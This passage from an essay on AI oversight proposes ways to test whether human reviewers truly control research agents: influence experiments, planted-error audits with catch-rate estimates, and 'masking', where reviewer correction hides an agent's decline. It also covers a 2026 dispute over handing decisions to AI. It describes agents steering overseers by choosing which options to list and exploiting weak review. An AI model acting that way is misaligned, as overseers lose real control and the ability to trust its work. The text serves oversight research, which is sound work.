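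The recommendation appears to have changed about 15 of 50 choices, or 30%, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 46%. The lab could then move the recommendation to the other experiment. If overseers chose that one 45 times, they would be following the agent almost regardless of what it recommended.

This measures influence, which isn't necessarily bad, since the agent may know something that the overseers need to hear. But a lab that believes its people choose the experiments should want to know if a third of the choices depend on a line at the top of the file. The repeat has to include options that the agent left out, or it won't measure the influence an agent has by deciding which options to list.

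Records of refusals show whether a refusal lasts. Suppose overseers refuse 12 proposals in a year, and nine are reworded and then approved without new evidence. Only three of the refusals changed the final decision. A lab should also record what it gave up because of each refusal. If overseers have only refused experiments that mattered little to it, nobody knows whether they could delay a release.

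### An audit of 200 approvals

A lab can plant errors in requests for approval to test whether its overseers would notice a reason to refuse. Suppose it plants an error in 20 of 200 requests. The overseers catch six of the planted errors, find three genuine ones, and approve the other 191 requests.

The reviewers caught 6 of the 20 planted errors, or 30%. If they understood about the same share of the requests, the agents had real authority over the other 70%, or about 140 of the 200, even though a person signed every approval. With so few planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

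The lab can also estimate how many genuine errors overseers missed. If they catch 30% of those too, the three they found imply about ten in all, so about seven are now in the approved work. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, the number missed could be as low as three or as high as 22. The lab could not have made this estimate from its approval records, which show only that overseers turned down nine requests.

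A catch rate of 30% may be tolerable for requests that can do little harm. If overseers must catch about 91% of errors, as in the earlier case, the lab should stop accepting this kind of work until they can.

An audit of this size can expose poor checking, but it can't establish that checking is good enough for dangerous decisions. Even if the overseers had caught all 20 errors, the lab could be 95% confident only that their true catch rate was above 86%. For the same confidence that the rate was above 91%, they would need to catch 32 in a row. If a wrong approval did 999 times as much harm as a right one did good, they would need to catch more than 330 in a row.

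The lab should also report the results by type of error. Suppose 10 of the 20 planted errors were bugs in code and 10 were faulty inferences, such as treating two tests with a common flaw as independent, and overseers caught six of the bugs but none of the faulty inferences. They have some real authority over whether the agents' code is correct, but the audit gives no evidence that they have any over how the results are interpreted, which is what the release decision depends on.

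### When correction hides a worsening agent

If reviewers are good at correcting an agent's mistakes and the lab looks only at the corrected work, the lab may not notice that the agent is getting worse. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this *masking*.

Let r be the share of the agent's results that are right before anyone corrects them, and c the share of its errors that reviewers catch and fix. The share that is right after correction is

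r + (1 − r)c.

In Azevedo's example, r is 0.667 and c is 0.70, so the corrected share is 0.90, which makes the agent look 1.35 times as good as it is. Two more cases, both invented, show how a decline can disappear completely.

| | Right before correction | Errors caught | Right after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 70% | 97% |
| The agent gets worse | 67% | 70% | 90% |
| The reviewers work harder to compensate | 67% | 91% | 97% |

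Between the first row and the last, the agent's error rate more than triples, but the finished work is just as good. A lab that judged the agent by that work might give it more authority. If reviewers then went back to catching 70% of errors, 10% of the results would be wrong, and if they stopped checking, a third would be.

If the agent gets any worse, the lab will also be unable to keep its work 97% correct, however much of it reviewers read. By Azevedo's formula for review capacity, reviewers who catch 91% of errors could have reached that level with the original agent by reading 77% of its results, but with the worse agent they have to read all of them.

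Azevedo concludes that an agent's authority should depend on its uncorrected results. A lab can arrange this by saving every first submission before a person or an AI checker changes it, and scoring a sample of those submissions. The sample matters more as labs add AI reviewers, because the overseer may see a report only after several systems have cleaned it up. Azevedo finds that this masking grows as a pipeline gains stages.

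This evidence comes from theory, simulations and one reconstructed workflow. The remedy also assumes that someone can tell which first submissions were right. On a fuzzy task the reviewers may share the agent's mistakes, and then the uncorrected score will be too high as well.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should keep these rights. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think humanity should do so in many cases. The story also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

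Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

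The economics of authority gives some support to the view that Axios attributed to the employees. A principal is better off handing a decision to an agent who knows much more than she does and wants nearly the same thing. Requiring a human signature can then cause delay and worse choices, and it adds no control if the human can't judge the decision. People already defer to experts in this way in many parts of life.

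But in the same models, delegation depends on how closely the agent's aims match the principal's, and nobody can yet measure that for a very capable AI. A mistake might also be irreversible, since people may be unable to take a right back from a system that can outmanoeuvre them. And many people think they are entitled to govern themselves even if a machine would do it better, which no improvement in AI would change. For decisions that people can't undo, the case for keeping the formal right is currently much stronger than the case for giving it up.

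Amodei's distinction is harder to apply to alignment research than to a car, where passengers can tell whether it took them where they wanted to go and investigators can study the crashes. Assessing whether agent N+1 is safe is a bounded task, but the answer helps determine which systems will make later decisions and how much people can check. A lab could automate the assessment as if it were any other task and hand over part of the power to govern along with it.

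Both sides of the dispute were arguing mainly about formal authority. A company could do what Altman and Wang asked and have a person sign off on every model, even if its reviewers caught six of twenty planted errors.
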